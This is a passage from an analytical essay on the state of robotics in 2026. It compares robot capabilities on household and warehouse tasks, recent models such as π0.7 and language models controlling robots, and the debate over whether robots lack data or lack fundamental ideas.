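| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Loaded dishwashers, wiped surfaces | One robot that does the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | Carried a bag out of a building | Removing the bag from its bin and closing it |
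| Sort packages | Validated | Sorted for an uncut hour at a claimed 95% accuracy | Use in a real warehouse |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated | Folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success | Commercial use on mixed clothing |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated | Put clothes away and made beds in unfamiliar homes | Success on the first try |
| Carry a person through a building | Pilot | Moved airport passengers between floors | One system with all the skills, and new buildings |
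| Deliver food | Pilot | Made paid deliveries by wheel and drone | Service beyond small zones |
| Pick and place varied items | Production | Handled warehouse goods with over 99% reliability | Free movement around the site |
| Manoeuvre underwater | Production | Inspected pipes and seabeds commercially | More than about two hours of battery life |

Two tasks are in early research, five work under significant limits, three are in the validated group, two are in pilots and two are in production. Only one of the four tasks in pilots or production involves much handling of objects.

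A task's category depends partly on how demanding its definition is. To pass the cooking task, a robot has to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, whereas the underwater task requires no manipulation. Some of the reliability figures are also inferences. Makers of underwater vehicles publish no official reliability figure, so Rivière and Denain put it well above 99% because several organisations have kept using the vehicles for years. That is a reasonable guess, but they are inferring reliability from deployment.

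Warehouse picking is the best case for robot manipulation. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items from storage and stows them at close to human speed, and can grip a book or a bag of sweets without damaging either. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in this kind of work is over 99% and may reach 99.9%. A robot handling 5,000 items a day would need help 50 times at 99% and five times at 99.9%. Vulcan can call for a person when it gets stuck, and it works in an area that people don't enter.

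DYNA Robotics has the best evidence of sustained work with cloth. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate, or about five bad folds. Its reported speed was 60% of a human's, which seems too high for one napkin every 100 seconds or so, unless the fold was elaborate. In commercial use, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check.

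A family's washing varies much more than towels and napkins, which are nearly identical. Physical Intelligence reported that its robot had a 95% success rate on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. The harder items took the robot at least ten times as long as a person. The robot could fold button-up shirts only if someone had already buttoned them.

Precise insertion is less reliable still. Physical Intelligence averaged 52% on Holson's Olympic tasks after collecting under nine hours of recordings for most of them, and it showed its robot using a key in only one lock. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace shoes, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task. For a messier version, it used 3,000 demonstrations and the robot succeeded 40% of the time.

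No robot had assembled a complete piece of IKEA furniture. In the closest attempt, at Berkeley, the robot handled only one type of plank, a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles to make it easier to grip. No robot had completed a recipe such as pasta or salad either. The robot arms that grill meat for professional chefs start with ingredients that people have already peeled and cut.

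### Why navigation is ahead of manipulation

Rivière and Denain conclude that robots can work autonomously where the setting is controlled or forgiving. Warehouses are controlled because their owners can arrange them around the robot. Battery factories are also controlled, which may explain the most impressive insertion result in the assessment. The Chinese manufacturer CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs. This job is difficult because the cables twist and sag.

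Navigation leaves more room for error than handling objects does. An error of ten centimetres rarely matters in a corridor but is far too much when reaching for a glass. A robot that is navigating also mostly avoids contact, so it doesn't have to control how hard it presses on things, and skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more dependably. Mining companies already run thousands of autonomous haulage trucks, and self-driving taxis operate in several cities.

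Long chores make manipulation harder still, because a robot has to get every step right. If each step succeeds with probability p and the robot can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing n steps is p^n. For a chore of 20 steps, 99% reliability per step gives an 82% chance of finishing, and 95% gives only 36%. Robots often retry a failed grasp, so the formula underestimates their chances on many chores. But it explains why a robot that succeeds with a single T-shirt 95% of the time can still often fail to finish a basket of laundry. Warehouse picking is easier in this respect, because a failed pick doesn't affect the next one.

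Walking has also improved a great deal. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, has shown a humanoid walking through snow for several hours at −47 °C, and software from Skild AI can keep a robot moving after a motor jams or a limb breaks. But robots can still fail unexpectedly. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that coped with almost every floor until it tripped on a rough, high-friction carpet. Agile movement is also a poor guide to how well a robot handles objects. Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, warned in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people draw misleading conclusions from a dancing humanoid that they wouldn't draw from a dancing robot arm.

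Navigation isn't solved either, at least when the route is described in ordinary language. Mistral AI's *Introducing Robostral Navigate* presents a model that follows such directions using one ordinary camera. On R2R-CE, a standard test, it succeeded on 76.6% of routes in buildings it hadn't seen. Deployed robots avoid much of this difficulty by staying in places their operators have mapped.

Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller obstacle. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person, but they can work 20 hours a day. The longer hours only partly compensate, because a robot can take at most two and a half times as long per task and still match one person's eight-hour shift. Speed matters less in homes, where a robot can take all afternoon to do the laundry while people are out.

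They consider transfer the main bottleneck. Warehouse robots can do without much of it, but a household robot should be able to handle new saucepans without retraining. The best evidence available in February came from laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Its older π0.5, trained on recordings from about 104 homes, tidied new homes nearly as well as a model trained in those homes. Nobody had shown that a robot could cope with the controls of an unfamiliar appliance, a nearly full dishwasher or dried-on food.

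### π0.7 and the gaps it narrowed

Physical Intelligence released its next model two months later. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA of about five billion parameters trained on good demonstrations, failed attempts, recordings of earlier robot models at work and videos of people. Mixing these would normally hurt performance, because a model that copies good and bad attempts alike performs somewhere between them. The company therefore labelled the recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. At run time an operator can ask for fast, top-quality work without mistakes, and the model imitates the recordings that carried those labels.

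The model can also receive a picture of how the scene should look a few moments later. A second model, originally an image generator and editor, creates the picture from the robot's current view and the instruction. The picture can show how to grip a fridge handle, which the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify.

On tasks in its training data, π0.7 matched specialist models from November 2025, each of which the company had tuned by trial and error for a single job, such as making espresso, folding laundry or building boxes. It folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour than the specialists. It did worse when the researchers removed either the labels or the recordings of earlier models. Making one model as good as several specialists is a real gain in breadth, but it is little evidence of transfer because the model had trained on these tasks.

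Separate tests measured how well the model's training transferred to new situations. The researchers ran 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions in sequence, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The model followed far more of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6. When told to put the rubbish in the dish bin and the dishes in the rubbish, it also did so much more often than the earlier models, which tended to repeat what they had seen in training.

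Ai and colleagues also had the model fold T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which they had recorded no laundry folding. The model got as far through the task as their most experienced human operators did when they first tried it on the same arms. That is impressive transfer to a new robot, but the human attempts set a low standard because the arms were unfamiliar and awkward to control remotely.

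In the most publicised result, a person talked the robot step by step through a new task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The researchers could then use such coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions. According to Live in the Future's *Physical Intelligence Trained Its Robot on 2 Air Fryer Episodes*, the training data contained only two recordings involving an air fryer. In one, a different robot pushed the air fryer shut, and in the other a robot put a plastic bottle inside.

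An AI-written news article, Machine Herald's *Physical Intelligence Unveils π0.7, a Steerable Robot Foundation Model* (2026), says coaching raised success on the task from 5% to 95%. That figure deserves some caution, but even if it is right, the person coaching the robot supplied much of the plan. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) itself claims only the "first signs" of an ability to recombine skills. Ai and colleagues admit that their training data are so broad that they can't easily tell how new a test instruction is.

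Even so, the model narrowed several of the gaps in Epoch AI's assessment. In February no robot had been shown taking a bag out of an indoor bin, but π0.7 replaced the bag in a trash can. People had prepared the ingredients for the earlier cooking robots, but π0.7 peeled cucumbers and carrots and sliced a whole courgette. It also used an unfamiliar appliance, with help. It did not complete the trash or cooking task as Epoch AI defined it, and Physical Intelligence ran all the tests itself. Outsiders may soon be able to run more tests of their own, because in October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to other robot owners in a beta programme.

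### Longer runs and quicker learning

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, ran the hour-long package-sorting demonstration in Epoch AI's assessment. In May 2026 it livestreamed its robots doing similar work. The company had planned to run them for eight hours but kept going. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that they had sorted more than 28,000 packages after 24 hours, or about one every three seconds, and more than 38,000 after 30 hours.

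Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said the robots had run all that time "without failure". That can only mean they never stopped working, because they did make mistakes. According to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, the roboticist Ayanna Howard pointed out that they put some packages down with the barcode facing the wrong way and knocked one off the belt. She also noted that they did only one small part of the sorting a logistics centre needs. The broadcast is good evidence of endurance, which short edited videos can't show. But the robots repeated one task throughout, so it didn't test whether they could apply their skills to other tasks, and the package count alone doesn't give an error rate.

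Skild AI says that its S1 model, announced in August 2026, can watch one video of a person doing an unfamiliar task and then attempt it. NVIDIA, whose technology Skild AI used, says the model does this without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning, and language models do it when they pick up a pattern from an example in their prompt.

*Skild AI launches S1* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that S1 succeeded on 66% of tasks it had never seen, while an equivalent model given written instructions instead of demonstrations succeeded on 9%. Some of the tasks took up to ten minutes and had dozens of steps. If the result holds up, it bears directly on learning a new recipe from a handful of demonstrations, the requirement that every cooking robot in Epoch AI's assessment failed to meet. But Skild AI ran the tests itself and has not published a paper, released the model weights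 or given the public access, so nobody outside the company can yet repeat them. The gap may also partly reflect how little written instructions convey about a ten-minute task.

Google DeepMind has also reported that skills learned on one robot sometimes transfer to another. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes one model that controls a pair of small research arms, a pair of larger industrial arms and the Apollo humanoid without further training for each. These are again the developer's own results, but three companies have now reported some transfer of a kind that Rivière and Denain found in February to be rare.

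### Language models that control robots directly

General-purpose language models have recently begun to control robots directly. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a chore into steps, such as fetching a rag and going to the spill, while other software handled the movements. Direct control was much harder. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports that in CaP-X, a test by NVIDIA and three American universities, none of twelve leading models could match the reliability of human-written robot programs in a single attempt.

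Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models handled objects far better by supervising a vision-language-action model (VLA) than by controlling the robot arm directly. But a language model supervising a VLA generally did worse than the VLA alone, although the best supervisors came close and could help with tasks the VLA couldn't do by itself.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, can itself choose the positions of a robot's gripper. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* calls this a "step function" over earlier models and says that Astra can control robots on basic tasks "zero-shot", meaning without examples of the task on that robot. Vedder, who worked on π0.7 and so isn't promoting his own employer's product, attributes the ability to pretraining on video from cameras worn by people and on recordings of remotely controlled robots. If he is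 right, Astra's training included plenty of robot data, and "zero-shot" means only that nobody trained it further for the particular robot.

Vedder cites an evaluation by Robocurve, a two-person company that, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, builds independent real-world tests of robots. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that Robocurve compared two ways of connecting Astra to physical robot arms, though this may not be the evaluation Vedder cites. The task was to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. The average cost of running the model fell from $164.34 per attempt to $12.72.

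These results support the claim about basic tasks, but ten attempts is a small sample. A robot that succeeds 74% of the time would get ten out of ten about one time in twenty. The improved version cost roughly $190 an hour to run, for work that a person would finish in seconds. The experiment is better evidence about the software around the model, since both versions used the same model.

Astra also briefly topped RoboDojo, a 42-task simulated test from a group of universities, ahead of specialised robot models such as π0.5, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. It did very well on tasks that depend more on knowledge than on dexterity, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models showed the opposite pattern, and Understanding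 Robots notes that a couple more precision tasks might have put another model first. Astra's difficulty with precise movements is consistent with earlier trials, in which it failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. But Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board. A robot that relies on it would need a smaller model for when the internet connection drops. For now, Astra must pause for seconds between movements to compute the next one, which rules out most real jobs.

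A larger test in November 2026 separated moving around from handling objects. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to operate a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks, Laurente-Ticong reports. Separate software kept the robot balanced. Each model practiced each task five times, then attempted it in scenes with new layouts and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts and scored 71 out of 100 with partial credit.

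All nine models got full marks for steering through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they put a total of five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. When the researchers tried a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, even though they had been told it was fragile. The results show the same divide between navigation and manipulation that Rivière and Denain found in real robots, though they don't show what the best robot system could do, because the robot was simulated and the models had no VLA to help them.

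### Lag, slowdown or fast growth

Robots clearly lag, but it is harder to establish how fast they are improving. Understanding Robots says that perhaps nobody knows. Most of the results above come from different tasks, robots and judges, so putting them in date order doesn't give a rate. For example, Figure's one hour at 95% accuracy and its later 30-hour broadcast measure different things.

The Artificial Analysis test gives one like-for-like comparison, because it ran older and newer versions of the same models on the same tasks.

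| Model family | Older version | Newer version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Astra | 46.1 (GPT-6) | 71.0 (GPT-6.2) | 24.9 |
| Claude Fable | 29.1 (5.1) | 57.5 (5.2) | 28.4 |
| OpenAI Sol | 33.1 (GPT-6.1) | 53.7 (GPT-6.2) | 20.6 |

The older Astra and Fable versions both came out in early September, so their successors gained about 25 points or more in under three months. That is very fast, but it reflects only one upgrade in each family, tested in simulation. None of the versions succeeded at laundry, so the gains came from other tasks.

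Specialised robot models have improved too. On RoboLab, a simulated test that NVIDIA maintains, Physical Intelligence's first π0 model, from 2024, completed 27 of 420 attempts (6.4%) on one set of tasks and ranked twentieth. The seventeenth-ranked model completed 26.7%. Newer models aren't always better, though. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 completed 10%, while π0-FAST, an older model from Physical Intelligence, completed 23.3%.

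NVIDIA reports that the simulation's ranking closely matches that of RoboArena, where volunteers compare models on real robots. This is some evidence that the simulation reflects performance on real robots. However, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, in a discussion of people gaming robot benchmarks, describes how some teams signed up to assess models for RoboArena and often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

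In November 2025, Physical Intelligence needed separate specialist models for espresso, laundry and boxes. By April 2026, it had one model that matched them. This is the clearest sign of rapid progress in robotics, and together with the gains on the BEHAVIOR household chores between 2025 and 2026, it looks much more like fast growth from a low base than like a slowdown. The evidence is strongest for simulated tasks and developers' tests of their own robots, and weakest for the work that people most want from a household robot. Ai2, a nonprofit that builds open robot models, still considers hours of dependable dishwasher loading far beyond most systems. Nobody has yet published repeated, independent measurements of such work in real homes, so either a slowdown or a speed-up there could go unnoticed.

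## The view that robots lack data

The simplest explanation of the lag is that the method that worked for language would also work for robots if there were enough data. Language models kept improving as developers gave them more text, and the same kind of network can learn to predict a robot's next movements. But while people had already put trillions of words on the internet, hardly anyone had been recording what a robot's cameras and motors do as it washes the dishes.

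Many people in the field hold some version of this view. When it announced a robot model in July, the electronics company Xiaomi (2026) wrote that the scarcity of good data had limited such models "more than anything else". The newsletter Understanding AI, whose reporter talked to dozens of founders, engineers and researchers in 2026, says most roboticists expect to need something like an internet-scale database of everyday tasks.

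A lack of data would also help explain why robots walk much better than they handle objects. Data for walking are easy to generate because a simulated robot can practise by itself. Figure said it could get "years of simulated demonstrations in a few hours", according to Understanding AI. Simulation works less well for handling objects, so developers have to record real movements, and they have far fewer of those. But handling objects is also harder in itself, so the difference in progress isn't decisive evidence.

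### The 100,000-year estimate

The best-known estimate of the shortfall comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. In *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings he knew of contained about one year of data, which people had taken just under a year to record. At that rate, he concluded, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. He meant this more as a provocation than a forecast, because he then recommended faster ways of collecting data, chiefly using conventional engineering to get robots into paid work.

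His editorial, published in the journal *Science Robotics*, refers to "commonly-accepted metrics" without setting out the calculation. On The Investor's Podcast's *THE REAL ROBOTICS TIMELINE W/ KEN GOLDBERG* (2025), he credited the original insight to Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence. It is easy to rebuild the estimate for text:

years = tokens / (tokens per word × words per minute × minutes per year)

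*The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) uses 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. Alibaba's 2024 model Qwen2.5-72B trained on 18 trillion tokens, or about 13.8 trillion words. At those rates, reading them would take 769 million hours, or about 88,000 years.

That is close to Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years, but it assumes reading 24 hours a day. A person reading eight hours a day would need 263,000 years. Goldberg's editorial counts both text and images, whereas in The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) he says the 100,000 years is for text alone. The rebuilt figure fits the interview better, since adding images would raise it. Neither problem matters much, because the estimate is only meant to give the right order of magnitude.

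The choice of language model matters much more. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take only about 1,500 years to read. By this measure, the data gap grew sixtyfold between 2020 and 2024 because developers trained language models on more text, even if nothing changed in robotics.

### How much robot data exists

Robot datasets have grown quickly since Goldberg made his comparison. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released ABC-130K, which they describe as the largest open set of teleoperated recordings. It has 134,806 recordings of a two-armed robot doing 195 tasks, such as folding boxes and taking credit cards out of wallets.

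Companies report much larger collections. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg report in *PRIME-1* that Ambi's machines had recorded over 200,000 hours of parcel sorting by January 2025. Generalist, a robotics start-up, reported 270,000 hours in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* in November 2025, and over half a million five months later. Xiaomi has 100,000 hours from people using handheld grippers with cameras, a method known as UMI, which needs no robot.

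The table converts these hours into Goldberg's unit. Its last two columns are calculated using 8,766 hours to a year and a target of 100,000 years, or 877 million hours. The table also includes the roughly 10,000 hours of data used to train Physical Intelligence's π0.

| Dataset | What was recorded | Hours reported | Years of non-stop recording | Growth needed to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
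| ABC-130K (2026) | Teleoperated robots | 3,553 | 0.4 | 247,000 times |
| π0 (2024) | Teleoperated robots | 10,000 | 1.1 | 88,000 times |
| Xiaomi (2026) | People using handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 times |
| Ambi (January 2025) | Robots sorting parcels | 200,000 | 23 | 4,400 times |
| Generalist (November 2025) | People wearing recording devices | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 times |
| Generalist (April 2026) | People wearing recording devices | 500,000 | 57 | 1,800 times |

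Goldberg's figure of one year matches the π0 row. But by November 2025, Generalist was adding over 10,000 hours a week, as much as the whole π0 dataset. At that pace, it would take about 24 more years to match the time a person would need to read GPT-3's training text, but nearly 1,700 years to reach 877 million hours.

The larger collections may not count as robot data under Goldberg's definition, which requires video combined with a robot's motion commands. Generalist says it trained its base models on data from low-cost devices that people wear while they work, without any robot data. Xiaomi adds robot recordings only in a later stage of training, including 7,200 hours that it collected in real homes. If recordings of people can't replace recordings of robots, the varied robot data in the table still amounts to less than two years. Ambi's 23 years of data come from robots but cover only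 one kind of job.

Generalist titled a section of its November announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Eight months later, Xiaomi still described the scarcity of data as the main obstacle, and said its own dataset had overcome it. Both companies were promoting new models and had an interest in presenting their own recordings as the solution. Generalist acknowledges that its later model, GEN-1, can't do every task reliably. Half a million hours of data is therefore either still too little or not the only thing missing.

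### What an hour of robot data is worth

Goldberg's comparison equates an hour of reading with an hour of robot operation, although the two carry very different amounts of information. At 300 words a minute, a reader takes in 6.5 tokens a second. The BEHAVIOR recordings of simulated chores contain about 30 frames a second, each with three camera views. If a model turned every view into 100 tokens, it would receive 9,000 tokens a second, almost 1,400 times as many as the reader. At that density, Generalist's half a million hours would contain about 16 trillion tokens, nearly as many as Qwen2.5-72B's training text, and the data gap would nearly disappear.

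That count is far too high, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton makes a rougher but more sensible estimate of one useful token per frame, at ten frames a second. His ten tokens a second are close to the reader's 6.5, so Goldberg's hour-for-hour comparison is about right if Paxton's guess is correct. Paxton says that robots would need much less recording time if each frame turned out to be more useful than he assumes.

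Recordings of different attempts at a task are also repetitive. ABC-130K contains about 690 recordings per task on average, each lasting about a minute and a half. Ambi's machines sorted over 100 million parcels in their 200,000 hours, or roughly 500 an hour. A model trained on more of these parcels might learn something about unusual packaging, but it would learn nothing about opening a fridge.

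Developers also cannot freely substitute one kind of data for another. When Satish and colleagues pretrained their model on public image collections instead of Ambi's own warehouse images, its error in judging depth was 23% higher. Generalist found that the quality and diversity of its recordings mattered more than their volume. Companies usually publish the total hours of their data, which measures neither quality nor diversity.

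Paxton estimated how long a robot company would need to collect 2 trillion tokens, the amount of text used to train Meta's Llama 2 model. One robot collecting ten useful tokens every second would take about 6,300 years. Robots break down and much of what they record is useless, so he raised the estimate to 70,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots would cut that to 70 years. He then assumed that simulation and human video would each reduce the need for robot data tenfold, which brought the time down to about eight months.

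Most of the optimism comes from the last two steps, and Paxton admits that the savings may not multiply. Simulation and human video might teach a model much the same things and leave out the hard part, which could be the contact between gripper and object. His target, Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens, is also modest by current standards. With Qwen2.5-72B's 18 trillion, eight months becomes more than six years. Still, his calculation is a good answer to anyone who takes the 100,000 years literally, because a thousand robots can work at once.

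A larger problem is that Goldberg and Paxton both based their target on language models' training data, without measuring how much data a robot needs. Goldberg told The Robot Report that robots would probably need much more data than language models, because physical work is more complex. But they might need less, since a household robot doesn't need to know French history or tax law. People found language models useful long before the models were trained on 88,000 years' worth of text, and robots already fold towels for paying customers after training on a tiny fraction of that amount.

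The 100,000-year estimate concerns only D, the amount of data in the scaling formula, and leaves out the error floor and the exponent. Someone could therefore accept Goldberg's arithmetic and still think that robots need a better method, or consider it meaningless and still expect another million hours of data to help a great deal.

### Why robot data is expensive

Interconnects' *A realistic path to robotic foundation models* points out that language-model developers can do almost everything remotely, from scraping data to testing the result. Robot developers have no such data to scrape and must test their models in the real world. Teleoperation is the most direct way to produce the data, but it is slow and tedious.

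Goldberg compares teleoperation to puppetry. The operator has to choose every motion of the robot as it folds a towel, and each attempt yields a few minutes of video and motor positions. Someone then has to unfold the towel before the next attempt. Even if those resets took no time, eight hours of work would produce only eight hours of data, as Goldberg told The Robot Report. Recording 877 million hours would take about 438,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

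Operators also feel little of what the robot touches. A person tying a shoelace can feel it start to slip, but an operator usually has to see this on camera. Generalist says that delays, poor visibility and the lack of force feedback make teleoperated movements slower and less fluid. This makes the data worse as well as more expensive, because a model trained to imitate hesitant movements will reproduce the hesitation.

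But people can do very delicate work without touch. For many years, surgical robots gave surgeons no tactile feedback, Goldberg said on The Investor's Podcast, and surgeons still used them to sew up wounds and take out gallbladders. They judged the forces by watching the tissue deform. This suggests that the lack of touch needn't prevent useful recordings, at least with highly trained operators, though most data-collection projects can't hire people with a surgeon's training.

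The equipment has become much cheaper. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton recalls that a single Franka research arm cost about $30,000. A mobile kit with four arms, based on the ALOHA design, now costs only slightly more. He considers ALOHA and the handheld UMI gripper more important to the recent boom than advances in models, because they let ordinary laboratories collect data. People can record data with the grippers without a robot, but the work still takes staff. *FastUMI‑100K* (2025) used ten data collectors and three technical staff to make 600 hours of recordings.

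Paxton guesses that running 1,000 robots for a year on varied tasks would cost about $1 billion. At that price, 100,000 robot-years would cost about $100 billion, which is conceivable if enough companies expected to earn it back.

Varied data may be harder to get than many hours of data. Factories had more than four million industrial robots in 2023, Paxton notes, but robots that weld the same joint all day produce little data that a household robot could use, and Goldberg says that companies save little of it. Robots doing varied work in homes would be a much better source. Deepak Pathak, the chief executive of Skild AI, told Understanding AI that this is a "chicken-and-egg problem", because robots need to be fairly capable before anyone will use them, and making them capable takes data.

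Some companies are therefore paying for variety. In May 2026 a start-up called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free. The cleaners would wear cameras under the brims of their caps, and Shift planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. According to Understanding AI, the offer may have been a gimmick. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, had collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data within a year.

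### The 2025 debate

The International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in Atlanta closed in May 2025 with a debate entitled "Data will solve robotics and automation: true or false?", moderated by Goldberg. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech and Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for "true". Aude Billard of EPFL, the Swiss university, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for "false". *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), a written version of the debate, appeared in *Science Robotics* that August.

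The sides the six speakers argued aren't a reliable guide to what they believe. *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025) reports that the organisers assigned the sides, and that the speakers started with extreme positions before moving towards their own. All six respected hybrid approaches. This may be why MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* presents Garg as an advocate of combining data with models, even though he spoke for the data side.

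"Models" here mostly means equations and rules written by engineers, such as the physics of a moving arm. Rus argued that these work in controlled settings and fail outside them, and that nobody can write down the physics of folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Her laboratory records volunteers cooking, with sensors that track their gaze and fingertip pressure. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of other tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers would once have programmed by hand. This was the best evidence offered for the data side, because it resembles what happened with language models.

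Garg's argument was more about how science develops. Robotics is split into many communities with their own methods, and he thought data could give them a common foundation. Engineers built steam engines before anyone understood thermodynamics, and he expected roboticists to build capable robots before they could explain them. He thought waiting for the theory would lead to "analysis paralysis".

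Billard replied that data is necessary but insufficient. She compared a dataset to a library, which is useful only to someone who reads the books and works out what they have in common. She said that students need good examples rather than more of them, and that only data that adds new information is worth collecting. This is a strong objection to judging a dataset by its hours, and Generalist's finding about quality and diversity supports it. It is a weaker objection to collecting data, since a company can collect more varied recordings.

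Park objected to the energy and water that large models consume and made fun of the tedium of recording demonstrations by hand. He also warned that a robot which handles more than 99 per cent of situations can still cause a catastrophe in the rest. Supporters of the data approach could answer that hand-written models miss rare situations too, and Rus argued that recordings capture some that programmers would never think of. But Park is right that rare events take the most work to record. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 10,000 hours, the whole π0 dataset would contain about one example of it.

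An audience member asked how much fluid dynamics a bird knows. Billard said the bird has a model of the air in its brain, just not one written in equations. That answer helps the data side, since a trained network can also contain a model that nobody wrote down. Another questioner asked about synthetic data. The question exposed a weakness in the data side's position, because the simulators that produce such data have to be built from models.

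Kaelbling offered a useful way to frame the disagreement when she described intelligence as a combination of data and priors (what a system knows before it sees any data) and asked how much of each a robot should have. Knowledge of physics, for example, could reduce the number of recordings a robot needs. Garg later took a compatible position in *The age of empiricism in Physical AI*, where he calls data "indispensable and foundational" but says that whether data-driven methods are sufficient is still in question. Both sides therefore think robots need more data, but they differ on how much else is needed.

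### Whether the recipe is known

The strongest version of the data view also requires the training method to be settled. Rus cast doubt on this, even though she was arguing for the data side. She said that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, were unsuitable for robots. She recommended state-space models, which carry information forward from one moment to the next and, she said, need less data. She may have been too pessimistic, since developers have mostly kept using transformers and have made a lot of progress with them. But even among transformers, the details matter a great deal.

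Allshire and colleagues tested this by training several models on the same 7,000 hours of robot recordings. They gave each model 50 trials on each of three tasks: throwing bottles into a bin, loading plates into a rack and turning mugs the right way up. Three of the models were VLAs that differed only in how a large vision-language model passed information to the small network that produced movements. The best averaged 33% success, the next 4%, and the third never completed a task.

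The best version condensed the large model's output into a short summary that adjusted every layer of the small network. In the worst, the small network received the full output and had to select the relevant parts. The result shows that a developer with plenty of data can still get a useless robot. It doesn't show that robotics lacks a fundamental idea, because a change like this is ordinary engineering and the team adapted the successful version from an earlier robot model. Even the best model in the comparison succeeded at the mug task only 2% of the time, after training on twice as many hours of data as the largest open dataset contains.

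## The view that robots lack fundamental ideas

Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years can also support the opposite view. If present methods need that much experience to produce a general-purpose robot, while a child needs only a few years, the methods themselves may be deficient. Spending money on more recordings would then delay work on the real problem, which is how to learn more from each hour of recording.

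### The argument from children

The argument has four premises:

- Present methods would need something like 100,000 years of recorded experience to produce a general-purpose robot.
- A child learns to handle everyday objects in a few years.
- The child's advantage lies in how it learns, not in what it is born with or how its body is built.
- Nobody can collect 100,000 years of robot experience, or a good enough substitute, at a feasible cost.

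Someone who accepts all four should conclude that robots need a different way of learning.

The claim about children seems correct. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Generalist already has 31 times as many hours of recordings, but it doesn't claim that its robots can do every task reliably. So the number of hours can't fully explain why robots lag behind children.

Hours may be the wrong unit, though. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, often points out that the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes. The text used to train Qwen2.5-72B is about 7 × 10^13 bytes, at four bytes per token. LeCun uses this comparison to argue that AI should learn from video because text contains too little. But it also undermines the idea that children learn from very little data. Much of what reaches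 the eye is repetitive, as robot video is, and nobody knows how many of those bytes a child uses.

A child also gets a better kind of experience. It decides what to try next and can repeat an experiment until it works, whereas a robot that learns from recordings only sees what someone else chose to do. Some of the child's advantage may come from touch. Robots have little sense of touch, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks considers a main obstacle to dexterity.

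The usual reply is that evolution has given the child a head start. A foal can walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how from experience. If most of the learning happened through evolution over hundreds of millions of years, a fair comparison would count those years too, and the child would look less efficient.

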